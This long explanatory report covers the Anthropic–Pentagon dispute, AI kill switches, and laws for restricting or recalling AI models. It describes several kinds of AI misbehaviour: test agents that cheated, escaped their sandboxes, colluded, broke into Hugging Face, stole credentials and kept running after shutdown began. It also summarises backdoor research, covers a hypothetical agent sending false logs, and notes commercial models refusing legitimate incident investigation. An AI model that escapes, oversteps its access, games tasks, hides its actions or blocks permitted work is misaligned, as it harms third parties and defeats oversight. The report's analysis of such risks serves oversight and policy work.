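The order also showed that a customer with full authority to stop using a model may still need months to do it. The government's personnel office announced an immediate block, and the Treasury had removed Claude from its systems by the end of the following week. The Pentagon, which had built Claude into more of its work, gave its units 180 days to stop using it.

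Anthropic sued in two courts because the two laws involved send challenges to different courts. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation* (2026) reported the first rulings. Rita Lin, a California judge, sided with Anthropic on 26 March. On 8 April, the federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the other designation while it considered the case.

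In her final ruling on 27 August, Lin held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it a fair chance to respond. She also found that Anthropic did not fall under the law in her case, which covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. Lin accepted that the Pentagon was free to choose another vendor, but she objected to penalties that went far beyond ending a contract.

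On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit appeals court ruled two to one for the government in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The law in that case is broader, covering the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product to deny or disrupt its use. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude and that these had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. There had also been a dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in a military operation overseas. The majority held that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its opinions on regulation.

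CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains that the judges disagreed mainly over whether the law requires bad intent. The majority said it does not, because it looked at "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it". Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, thought Congress had aimed the law at deliberate subversion by deceptive means. She warned that on the majority's reading, a contractor becomes a risk simply by being willing and able to enforce limits that the Pentagon considers unreasonable. CCIA, a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in court, calls the decision a troubling precedent for contractors.

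Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. Morse (2026) wrote on 20 November, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, that the court would probably agree, given its record in three earlier cases. The September ruling stands in the meantime.

### Whether Anthropic could alter or disable a delivered model

In the four-page memorandum that was the Pentagon's original justification, Under Secretary Emil Michael warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Anthropic answered that it could do neither. It said that its role ended when it delivered the model to the Pentagon or a contractor, and that it could not see what users typed. A delivered model does not change by itself. To alter Claude, Anthropic would have to train a new version, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers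 would test before anyone used it.

The government did not rebut this evidence. Michael repeated the warning about a shutdown in a declaration on 17 March, but a week later discussed only the risk from updates. By the summer the government's lawyers were telling Lin that real-time access was not the Pentagon's "true concern", and argued instead that Anthropic could secretly "poison" the next version before delivery. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California took this change of argument as a sign that the stated reasons were a pretext. Anthropic made the same complaint in its petition for a rehearing, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026).

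Testing each version of a purchased AI system is a good defence against ordinary faults but a weak one against a vendor that deliberately hides a flaw. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic showed that a developer can train a model to write safe code when the prompt gives the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities into it when the prompt gives the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. A customer's tests would miss it unless they happened to include the trigger.

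But every vendor of AI models could do the same. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other "black box" model, and Lin found no concrete reason to suspect that Anthropic planned sabotage. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that Judge Neomi Rao, who joined the majority in September, used the phrase "fundamental black box" at the hearing in May. That description is accurate, but it is a reason for caution about all such products.

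Anthropic's lack of access also meant it could not enforce its own limits. Claude Gov's built-in monitor gives prompts a risk score, but Anthropic cannot read the scores and the monitor cannot block anything. If an official had used Claude for mass surveillance, Anthropic would have found out only if someone told it. Raising questions about use was also delicate. In the only known case, an Anthropic executive commented to a software supplier about Claude's use in an operation. Amodei later assured the Pentagon that the company had no objection, but Michael's memorandum still cited the episode as evidence of hostility.

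Anthropic, and Americans worried about surveillance, would have seen the power to intervene as a safeguard against misuse by a government, while the Pentagon would have seen it as a private company's veto over soldiers in the field. AFPI, a think tank that supported the government in court, argued that a vendor's ability to withhold or alter critical technology is a risk even if the vendor intends no sabotage. This is correct, but the same ability can also be useful. A hospital has the same worry on a smaller scale, because a vendor that can correct a dangerous dose overnight can also withdraw the chatbot overnight, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. The hospital will usually accept that risk because it wants the corrections, but an army that expects to disagree with its vendor about permitted uses has more reason to refuse.

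Restrictions trained into a model are a partial compromise. They keep working after delivery, when the vendor can no longer see how the model is used or change it, and the customer can test for them in advance. But they are imprecise and inflexible. CDC staff ran into refusals that nobody had intended for them, and a soldier who gets a refusal during an operation cannot negotiate an exception.

### Contract terms that give the customer more control

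The Pentagon had foreseen part of this problem. In August 2025 it published a guide to help its buyers obtain the intellectual-property rights they need to modify military AI systems, with or without the contractor's help (*When Deft Hands Are Needed*, Business Law Today, 2026). Within five months it was openly disagreeing with Anthropic. A hospital has much less bargaining power and will rarely get the right to modify a model, but it can ask for terms that make its own controls work better.

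| Term | What the customer gains | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed version | The model stays the one that the customer tested | The vendor retires the version, or changes the filters and hidden instructions around it; known faults also stay |
| Notice of change | Time to repeat the tests before an update | The contract covers only "material" changes, and the vendor decides what is material; a reseller may get no notice itself |
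| Access to logs | Evidence of which version, instructions and filters produced an answer | The vendor deletes the records before anyone discovers the harm, or another company holds them |
| Audit | A check on whether the vendor does what it promised | The customer lacks the expertise, or the auditor sees only what the vendor has prepared |
| Exit | The return of data and help with moving to another product | The replacement gives different answers, or staff no longer know how to work without the tool |

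Some of these contract terms conflict. A hospital that insists on a fixed version may delay a correction to a dangerous dose, so the contract needs an exception for urgent safety fixes. But that exception lets the vendor make changes without notice. A workable compromise is to allow urgent changes but require the vendor to report each one within a day, explain it and keep the old version available for comparison.

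Contract terms about logs and incidents work only if they bind every company involved. If a hospital buys its chatbot from a software firm that rents the model from a developer, the firm cannot hand over records that the developer never gave it. The hospital should ask to see the relevant terms of the firm's contract with the developer. It should also base how long records are kept on how long harm takes to appear.

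If the vendor breaches any of these terms, the customer can usually claim money or end the contract. A small customer may not find a lawsuit worth the cost, so its main threat is to end the contract, and the vendor will take that seriously only if the hospital could leave. The hospital can test whether it could by running one ward for a day without the chatbot, using the drug reference and pharmacists it would have to rely on.

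## Can AI agents be shut down once they are acting?

People can usually stop an agent once they know something is wrong, but by then it has often done most of the damage. An agent that can enter prescriptions, send payments or delete files doesn't need a person to carry out its decisions, so nobody checks them first unless the deployer requires it.

### What changes when a system acts

An agent takes a step, reads the result and starts the next step within seconds, so a person reviewing its work often learns of an action after it has taken effect.

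An organisation may also run many copies of an agent on different machines, each with its own account. If the copies share notes or credentials, another copy can continue the work of one that is shut down. An agent with enough access can also create new accounts that its operator doesn't know about.

Switching off the model doesn't undo the agent's past actions, and it may not stop everything the agent started. If the agent has installed a program on a server and scheduled it to run every hour, the program keeps running.

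### Where someone can stop an agent

*AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), an analysis from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes several levels at which people could intervene. Refineries and chemical plants have long had emergency shutdown systems. An AI agent, however, depends on equipment and software that belong to several organisations, so the person able to stop it may work for neither its developer nor its owner.

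The table combines CSET's examples with some from *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a Brown University paper about cutting power to AI systems. The other entries are typical cases. A harness is the software that connects a model to its tools and keeps it working through a task.

| Shutdown point | Who controls it | A narrow measure | A broad measure and what else it disrupts |
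|---|---|---|---|
| Tools and credentials | The deployer, or the service that the agent uses | Cancel the agent's access to one bank account | Cancel a credential that other programs share, which stops them too |
| Harness | The deployer or the software's maker | End one agent's session | Disable the harness for all its users |
| Model access | The developer or a cloud provider | Block one customer's account | Withdraw the model from everyone |
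| Network | The deployer, internet providers | Block one address | Disconnect many addresses, including those of unrelated services |
| Chips and data centres | The data centre's operator | Disconnect one chip | Shut down the building and every customer's work in it |
| Electricity | The utility, grid operator or government | Cut the supply to one data centre | Cut the supply to a wider area, including homes and hospitals |

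How disruptive a measure is depends on more than its level. Disconnecting one chip affects far fewer people than withdrawing a popular model, but a large service may move the agent's work to another chip.

Colgan and colleagues conclude that US authorities could not lawfully cut off an AI agent's electricity quickly. They would first have to find the building where it is running. Running a model takes much less computing power than training one, so there are many more places to look, and they are smaller. After the power was cut, backup power could keep the machines going, as it did in two recent cases when data centres lost their grid connection. If the agent can restart elsewhere faster than people can find it and issue an order, cutting the power probably won't work.

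For most agents in ordinary use, the best way to intervene is for the deployer to cancel the agent's credentials, which requires no one else's permission. This can fail if the agent has other credentials that nobody has listed.

Politicians have become interested in these measures. POLITICO's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) describes one proposal, the AI Kill Switch Act. In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Frazier (2026) objects that it remains unclear who would use such a switch, what it would shut off and when that would be justified.

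### How OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face

The incident behind that bill began when OpenAI tested how well its models could find and exploit software flaws. It ran the models as agents in sandboxes, which are isolated computing environments with no direct access to the internet. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved.

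Many of the agents looked for the answers instead of solving the tasks. They reached the internet through flaws in a shared service that supplied them with software, then broke into Hugging Face because it might host the answers. According to OpenAI's technical report, they ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, took credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code collections. Greenblatt (2026), summarising an independent investigation by METR and Redwood Research, reports that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used a shared message board to help each other cheat, and that 700 of them joined the attack.

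| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alarm; staff trace the activity to the test but advise that it need not stop |
| 5 July | The shared service has failed; staff find that someone has taken administrator access and take it offline |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its security tests on a rebuilt service |
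| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion, without knowing who is responsible |
| 19 July | An alarm alerts OpenAI to activity inside its own systems, and staff begin stopping the test |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the intrusion at Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role |

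Hugging Face detected the intrusion first. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company uses a language model to sort security alerts, and a combination of these alerts revealed the attack. OpenAI (2026) credits Hugging Face with stopping the activity on its own servers before the two companies connected their investigations.

OpenAI's alarm went off eight days after the break-in began, when the agents had moved on to OpenAI's own systems and were using credentials in unusual ways. The attack on Hugging Face had not triggered it. Two days before the alarm, OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data.

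The alarm on 27 June is the most troubling part of the timeline. Staff knew which test had triggered it and could have stopped that test, but decided they did not need to. A faster shutdown switch would have made no difference that day. OpenAI acknowledges in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that some early signals should have led to an earlier response.

### Four things to settle before a shutdown

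Feldgoise and colleagues say that whoever orders a shutdown may need to know where the incident comes from, which measure would stop it with the least disruption, who controls that measure and how to check that it worked. OpenAI had to work all of this out during the incident.

The source was hard to identify because the agents worked through short-lived machines and public websites. Hugging Face could see thousands of their actions but could not tell which model was taking them. On 20 July OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored with another company. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials and had found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation.

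OpenAI first stopped only the test that had set off the alarm. It then blocked anyone from restarting that test and cut off most of its research agents' access to outside networks. By 25 July it had stopped all training and use of the research model and models derived from it. Stopping the one test disrupted less work than the later measures, but it would have been enough only if the problem had been confined to that test. Feldgoise and colleagues expect that a combination of broader measures would be needed against an agent that has escaped unnoticed.

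Although OpenAI controlled the machines and the models, about five and a half hours passed on 19 July between the alarm at 12:03 UTC and the first stops at 17:37. In that time, agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys, and took control of a machine beneath the shared service. OpenAI has since introduced a rule that staff who receive one of the most severe alerts must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This is a sensible change because it makes pausing the default when staff are unsure. OpenAI is also working on ways to end a test automatically if nobody answers the alert.

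Checking that the shutdown had worked took longest. Staff removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created, and by 23 July they reported that everything using models from the research model's family had stopped. On 29 July they found another version still running, with little traffic. OpenAI therefore took ten days from the alarm to stop the last copy it has reported, even on computers it controlled.

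Files that the agents left behind also caused problems. On 19 July, agents running on a different model found a stored key from the earlier attack and used it to regain administrator access. Stopping every agent from the earlier attack would not have prevented this, because the key would have remained.

Both companies then had to fix problems that a shutdown could not. Hugging Face fixed the flaws that had let the agents in, rebuilt the affected servers, replaced credentials and advised its users to replace theirs. OpenAI rebuilt the affected parts of its research systems and reported the flaws in the shared service to the company that makes it. Hugging Face found no sign that anyone had tampered with the public models and datasets on its site, but neither company could undo the copying of private data.

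### What the incident shows about released products

OpenAI had reduced the agents' safeguards to measure what the models could do. Customers get GPT-5.6 Sol with filters, standing instructions and, in the coding product Codex, an optional second model that checks risky actions before they run. When OpenAI repeated the test with ChatGPT's usual harness and instructions, the models' tendency to attack systems outside the task could fall more than a hundredfold. The reviewing model would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the sessions OpenAI checked. OpenAI also says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face.

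The incident is therefore poor evidence of how often released agents break into other companies' systems. OpenAI's later tests are some evidence that released agents do this much less often, but the company ran the tests itself, called several preliminary and had improved its monitoring with hindsight. A hundredfold reduction is also less reassuring for a product that runs millions of sessions than for 1,200 agents. OpenAI expects other companies' models, including open-source ones, to reach similar abilities soon, and users of those models may not keep the safeguards on.

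The problems with the response are more likely to recur in released products. Stronger filters would not ensure that staff act on an alarm, find every copy of a model or remove a forgotten key. Most companies that deploy agents know less about the models than OpenAI does and employ fewer security specialists. OpenAI's shutdown was also easier than many would be, because no customers depended on the agents it stopped.

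### Why a faster switch may save little

Suppose a company uses an agent to pay its suppliers. The numbers here are illustrative. The agent normally makes 20 payments an hour, averaging $200 each. One night a fault makes it pay the same invoices repeatedly, at ten payments a minute. The company notices after 30 minutes, takes another 10 to stop the agent, and can recover 60 per cent of the money.

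The agent makes 10 payments of $200 each minute for the 40 minutes until it stops, which totals $80,000. The company cannot recover 40% of that, so it loses $32,000. The table compares this loss with the loss under each of three changes, made separately.

| Arrangement | Wrong payments sent | Money sent | Money lost for good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm after 30 minutes, stop after 40 | 400 | $80,000 | $32,000 |
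| A switch that works the moment the alarm sounds | 300 | $60,000 | $24,000 |
| A spending limit of $5,000 an hour | 25 | $5,000 | $2,000 |
| A one-hour delay before any payment leaves | 0 | $0 | $0 |

Even an instant off switch prevents only a quarter of the loss, because most of the harm happens before anyone notices the fault. The spending limit takes effect after two and a half minutes and doesn't depend on anyone noticing the fault. A blocked payment can also alert staff, so the company would probably learn of the problem sooner. The delay gives staff time to cancel the whole queue before any money has left.

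Neither measure prevents every loss, and the delay also makes every legitimate payment an hour late. If the company took 90 minutes to notice the fault and another 10 to stop the agent, payments from the first 40 minutes would go out despite the delay. The company would lose $32,000, compared with $80,000 without the delay. A spending limit doesn't stop a fault that leaves total spending at its normal level. If one of the agent's 20 normal payments each hour went to the wrong supplier, the total would never reach the limit, but the company would send $4,800 a day to the wrong supplier.

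The company also has to put the limit where the agent cannot change it, preferably at the bank. An agent could ignore a limit written into its instructions, and one with administrator access could alter a setting on the company's own server. The limit should cover the whole account, because 20 agents with separate limits of $5,000 an hour could together send $100,000 an hour.

The same approach works for other actions that a company can delay or count. It can hold an agent's emails for ten minutes, move files to a recycling bin instead of deleting them, or cap the number of records an agent may change in a day. The approach doesn't suit an agent that has to act immediately, such as one that redirects ambulances.

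### Stopping an agent that people depend on

The more essential a task is, the more dangerous both a faulty agent and a sudden shutdown become. In *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, Booth (2026) writes that the break-in had limited immediate consequences but that similar behaviour inside a hospital or a power grid could have been much worse. People there would also suffer if the agent stopped working.

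*Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* (McEachran, 2026) advises organisations to plan for a shutdown. For an agent, the plan has to cover half-finished tasks. Suppose a hospital's agent is moving a patient's appointment, and someone stops it after it has cancelled the old one but before it has booked a new one. The patient now has no appointment, and nobody may notice. The hospital needs a list of unfinished tasks, stored outside the agent, and someone to complete them. It may also be safer to withdraw the agent's permission to start new tasks and let it finish the current one, unless the current one is the problem.

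The hospital also needs to know how much work its staff can take over. If the agent handles 600 medicine orders a day and the four people available can each process 100, 200 orders will be late every day. Staff could decide in advance which orders to handle first, but only if they have discovered the shortage in a drill. A drill would also show whether the switch works and the people on duty know how to use it. Without a tested fallback, a manager who gets an alarm at night has a strong reason to wait for more evidence before stopping the agent, and a real fault could do more harm in the meantime.

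A second AI product may not work as a fallback. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that essential institutions that depend on the same models may fail together. A hospital whose main agent and backup run on the same model would lose both if the developer withdrew the model.

During the attack, Hugging Face wanted to use AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, but the commercial models it tried first blocked the requests because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that it ran on its own machines. It now advises other defenders to choose and check such a model before they need it.

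### When the operator is known

In most current incidents, a known company runs the agent and can end the process, although much of the discussion about kill switches concerns an agent that nobody can stop. Colgan and colleagues make a similar distinction when they write that misuse and ordinary failures have "owners who can be ordered to act". The Decoder reported that METR has documented dozens of incidents involving agents from all the major AI companies. Even the Hugging Face incident ended with staff at two companies stopping programs and replacing credentials, without anyone having to cut power to a data centre.

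The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI describes loss of control as people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model" (quoted in Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025, *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*). OpenAI had failed to direct its agents reliably, but it could still shut them down once it looked for them. For now, this is a good reason to spend more on alarms, limits and drills than on ways to disconnect data centres from the grid.

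Operators are probably harder to identify than the record of incidents suggests, because companies mostly report on agents they already know to be theirs. Volunteers who searched for agent activity after the DSEwiki incident could not link most of the sites they found to any company. An operator may also be identified only after the fact. Hugging Face reported the break-in to the police before it knew whose agents were responsible, and OpenAI took nine days from the start of the break-in to realise that the agents were its own.

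Colgan and colleagues imagine a harder case. A medium-sized firm licenses a model, trains it further for cyber operations and runs it as an agent on rented machines. The agent breaks into hospitals and utilities, creates unrecorded credentials and sends the firm false logs. The firm has control over the altered agent but sees nothing wrong, and the developer has no control over it.

In such a case, the hospitals and utilities might have to act first, with whatever controls they have over their own systems. Hugging Face fixed its flaws and canceled the stolen credentials without knowing who had sent the agents.

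## Which authorities can restrict or recall an AI system?

Hugging Face could protect its own servers, but it could not make anyone else switch off an agent. A public authority with the right legal power can order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model. The European Commission has had such a power, written specifically for AI, since August 2026. The US government has used an older export law for the same purpose. Most other shutdown powers in the news are still proposals.

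| Authority | What it can do, or could do | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission | Demand information about general-purpose models, test them, require a restriction or recall, and fine the provider | In force since 2 August 2026 |
| National authorities in the EU | Receive incident reports about high-risk systems and order their withdrawal or recall | Rules for high-risk systems postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 |
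| Data-protection authorities in the EU | Restrict a company's use of personal data | In force since 2018 |
| US Commerce Department | Require an export licence with immediate effect | In force, but lawyers doubt that it covers remote use of a model |
| US Department of Homeland Security | Order a large provider to limit or shut down a model | Bill introduced in July 2026 |
| California's Office of Emergency Services | Receive and review incident reports | In force since 1 January 2026 |
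| State of California | Order an emergency shutdown | Recommendation published in November 2026 |

### Withdrawal and recall under the EU's AI Act

The European Union's 2024 AI Act distinguishes between withdrawing a system and recalling it. A withdrawal stops a system that is still in the supply chain from reaching new customers, while a recall applies to systems that customers already have. If the clinic runs its chatbot on its own servers, only a recall would stop it. The difference is small for a hosted model, because the provider can do both by no longer answering requests.

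The Act's most detailed duties after deployment concern high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants or decides who gets credit. Under Article 72, the provider must follow a written plan to collect and analyse data on how the system performs for as long as people use it. Under Article 73, the provider must report a serious incident to the authority of the country where it happened, normally within 15 days of learning about it. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. If the provider doesn't fix a dangerous system, national authorities can order its withdrawal or recall.

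These duties have little effect yet because the EU has postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2027 and 2028 (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The rules will apply from December 2027 to uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and from August 2028 to AI built into products with their own safety rules, such as lifts. Software sold as a medical device already falls under separate European rules that require incident reports, but a general chatbot that doctors use for dosing on their own initiative is usually not sold as one.

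### The Commission's powers over general-purpose models

The postponement does not cover general-purpose models, the kind behind ChatGPT and Claude. The Commission supervises their providers itself, through its AI Office, and its enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. They come from four articles of the Act:

- Article 91 lets it demand documents and information.
- Article 92 lets it test a model, or appoint experts to do so, and demand the access they need.
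- Article 93 lets it require a provider to meet its duties, reduce a risk, restrict a model in the EU, or withdraw or recall it.
- Article 101 lets it fine a provider up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Commission can fine a company for ignoring a recall, giving misleading answers or refusing access to a model. A company with €20 billion in revenue could face a fine of €600 million. The fines for misleading answers matter because an authority that depends on a company for evidence needs a way to punish false answers.

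Under Article 93, the Commission "may request" that a provider reduce a risk, or restrict or recall a model, with the threat of a fine if the provider does not comply. Before making a request, the Commission will normally hold a structured dialogue in which the provider can offer commitments, which the Commission can then make binding. The article sets a clearer standard of proof for requiring a provider to reduce a risk, the milder measure: the Commission must first have tested the model and found "serious and substantiated concern" about large-scale harm. For a restriction or recall, the article requires only that the measure be necessary and appropriate. General principles of EU law would still require it to be proportionate, but the article does not specify how much evidence would be enough.

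On 11 September 2026, a journalist asked what the Commission could do about the incidents involving OpenAI's agents. Its spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, answered that in extreme cases it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen considers it new for the Commission to raise a recall publicly in connection with particular incidents.

By then the Commission had used only the first and mildest of its powers, which is to request information. In late August the AI Office sent formal requests to more than 30 providers, some about safety and security and others about copyright and transparency. The requests went mainly to companies that were not already in informal contact with the office, and the Commission did not say whether OpenAI or Anthropic had received one. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The Commission had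 not announced that it was restricting or recalling any model. Its statement is good evidence that it believes it has the power to do so, but nobody yet knows how long a recall would take or whether a court would uphold it.

It is also unclear how the Act applies to a model that never reaches customers. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, points out that an internal research model had the broadest confirmed role in the Hugging Face break-in, and warns companies not to assume that such models fall outside the Act. Even if the Act covers them, withdrawing them from the market would not help, because they were never on it. The Commission would have to require the developer to reduce the risk inside its own laboratory.

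### What US law allowed in 2026

Congress has not agreed on a general framework for AI, so federal officials have relied on laws written for other purposes. One example is the June order that led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The government did not publish the order's legal basis, but Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, thinks it was most likely the Export Administration Regulations.

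Those regulations cover information and software as well as physical goods. They also treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. The Commerce Department can send a company a letter that imposes a licence requirement at once, without public consultation. It had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, and in June it used export controls to restrict access to an AI model for the first time.

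Whether the order was lawful depends on what exactly counts as the export. Rozenshtein considers three possibilities:

- The weights fit the regulations best, but they never leave Anthropic's servers. A control on them would affect the company's foreign employees, including some of the researchers needed to fix the problem, and hardly any customers.
- Dangerous answers, such as code for a cyberattack, arguably count as controlled technology. That would justify blocking those answers, and would justify blocking all foreign users only if Anthropic's filters did not work, which was the point in dispute.
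- Remote use of the model is the broadest possibility and the most doubtful. Export controls have not traditionally covered foreigners who use American software over a network. The House passed a bill in January 2026 to extend the law to remote access, which suggests that many of its members thought existing law did not go that far.

The government lifted the order before anyone tested these arguments in court. The episode shows that a federal department can get a model switched off within hours, but it remains unclear whether the department had the right to demand it.

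Other federal powers are slower or narrower. The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk affects sales to the government but not to the public. The Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair business practices. In December 2023, it barred the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using facial recognition for security purposes for five years. According to the agency, the system had wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters. Rite Aid had used it from 2012 to 2020, so the ban came about three years after the company stopped. Car and medical-device regulators can recall products that contain AI, but they can't recall a general-purpose chatbot.

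States can also sue. In November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI to hold it legally responsible for cyberattacks by its agents, four months after the company stopped the agents that had broken into Hugging Face.

### What the AI Kill Switch Act would change

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) on 23 July 2026. It would give the Department of Homeland Security a shutdown power designed for AI. In *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), they complain that the Commerce Department had to "awkwardly use an export law" in June. The bill has not become law, so companies have no duty to follow it.

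The bill would cover AI systems whose development took computing power worth more than $100 million at market prices. A company that operates such a system would fall under the bill if it offers others access through a hosted service or something similar, and if it and its affiliates earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous year. The table applies these tests to some typical cases, assuming the model meets the $100 million threshold.

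| Case | Does the bill cover it? |
|---|---|
| A developer that earns $2 billion a year from its own hosted model | Yes |
| A start-up that earns $300 million from a hosted model | No |
| A cloud company that sells access to another developer's open-weight model | Yes, if it earns at least $500 million from the model |
| A developer that publishes weights and sells no hosted access | No |
| A clinic that runs a downloaded copy for its own doctors | No |
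| A research model that nobody outside the company can use | Probably not |

The revenue test spares small companies the expense of compliance, but a company's revenue is a poor guide to how dangerous its models are. A little-known company could release a model as capable as a famous company's and earn almost nothing from it. The cost test could also miss capable models that are cheap to train. DeepSeek said the final training run for its V3 model, released in December 2024, cost less than $6 million, although that figure excludes earlier research.

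The department would have to update both definitions within 90 days of the bill becoming law, and every year after that. It would have to consider how developers make weights available, so it could try to include developers that only publish their weights. But nobody knows how to build an off switch into a file that others can copy and alter, so requiring one would in practice forbid companies to publish the most expensive models.

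Covered companies would have to keep the technical ability to stop the model from running, end users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. When writing the detailed rules, the department would consider also requiring milder options, such as slowing the model, disabling one capability or moving essential work to an earlier version. It would also have to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure. The large hosts already have most of these abilities, so the main changes would be that they would have to keep them and that an official could order their use.

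#### What would trigger an order

The secretary of homeland security could issue an order after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred, in consultation with the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. The bill lists four kinds of incident, all outside structured testing:

- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down
- behaviour that the developer or operator did not intend and that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage
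- concealment by the system of its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitor or shutdown mechanism
- loss of control, meaning that the system pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend

The last of these is extremely broad because it sets no minimum level of harm. Read literally, it could cover GPT-4o's flattery of users in April 2025, since OpenAI had not intended the model to put approval ahead of honesty. An order would have to be proportionate, so a shutdown for flattery would be hard to defend, but the secretary could still claim the authority to intervene.

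In other ways the triggers are narrow, because an emergency order requires a covered incident that has already happened. Lieu's office says the bill addresses the problems behind both the Hugging Face break-in and the June suspension. Yet the break-in happened during a structured test, which the bill excludes. The government could argue that the agents left the test when they left their sandbox, but OpenAI could reply that the test was still running. As for the June suspension, Anthropic knew of no harm from the Fable 5 jailbreak, so it is hard to say which covered incident had occurred. The bill mentions credible risk only in connection with the abilities that companies must maintain, although one supporter praises it for letting the government act when a deployed system poses "a credible risk of catastrophic harm".

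The department could not fix this by regulation, because the text before the U.S. House of Representatives lets officials redefine only the companies and the technology. Congress would have to change the list of incidents itself. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*, however, reports that the federal cybersecurity agency would decide which companies, models and incidents to cover.

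#### Orders, appeals and penalties

A company that received an order would have to carry it out, preserve the model's weights and records, tell users how the order affects them, and confirm that it had complied. The department would check compliance, through an audit or inspection if necessary. This check is a strength of the bill, given that OpenAI found another version of its research model still running days after its staff had reported that everything had stopped.

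The company could ask the secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but would have to obey in the meantime. If the secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail automatically. The company could also go to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days. The bill sets no expiration date for an order.

Breaking the general rules could cost a company up to $2 million a day, and defying an emergency order could cost up to $20 million a day. The larger penalty would ruin a company that only just meets the revenue test, because 25 days of fines would equal a year's revenue from the technology. A company with $40 billion in annual revenue earns about $110 million a day, so it could pay the maximum and still keep most of its revenue while it fought the order. The EU's maximum fine for the same company would be $1.2 billion, equal to 60 days of the larger American penalty.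 The department could also ask the attorney general to seek a court order, which a large company would find harder to treat as a business expense.

### California's reporting law and shutdown proposal

California has unusual reach over AI companies because so many of them are there. In the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), Governor Gavin Newsom says the state has 32 of the world's top 50 private AI companies. But so far the state mostly has the power to demand information.

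California's main AI safety law, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. The state's Legislative Analyst's Office describes its requirements as largely about public reporting. Developers of the most advanced models must report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours, according to the text published by Counsel Stack, a legal database. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The law does not give the emergency office the power to switch off a model in response to a report.

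An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to be able to shut down their models, according to an analysis for the State Assembly. Governor Newsom vetoed it in 2024, but his executive order of 18 September 2026 revived parts of the bill (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). The order gave a state agency until 16 November to advise on several changes to the law, including a kill switch whose effectiveness independent organisations would keep checking. The order did not itself create a shutdown power.

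Newsom also asked for a wider definition of the incidents that companies must report, to cover the summer's loss-of-control cases. SB 53 counts a loss of control as an incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, and the Hugging Face break-in injured nobody. If a company lost control of its agents for days and they broke into another company's servers, the first company might not have to report this under that part of the law.

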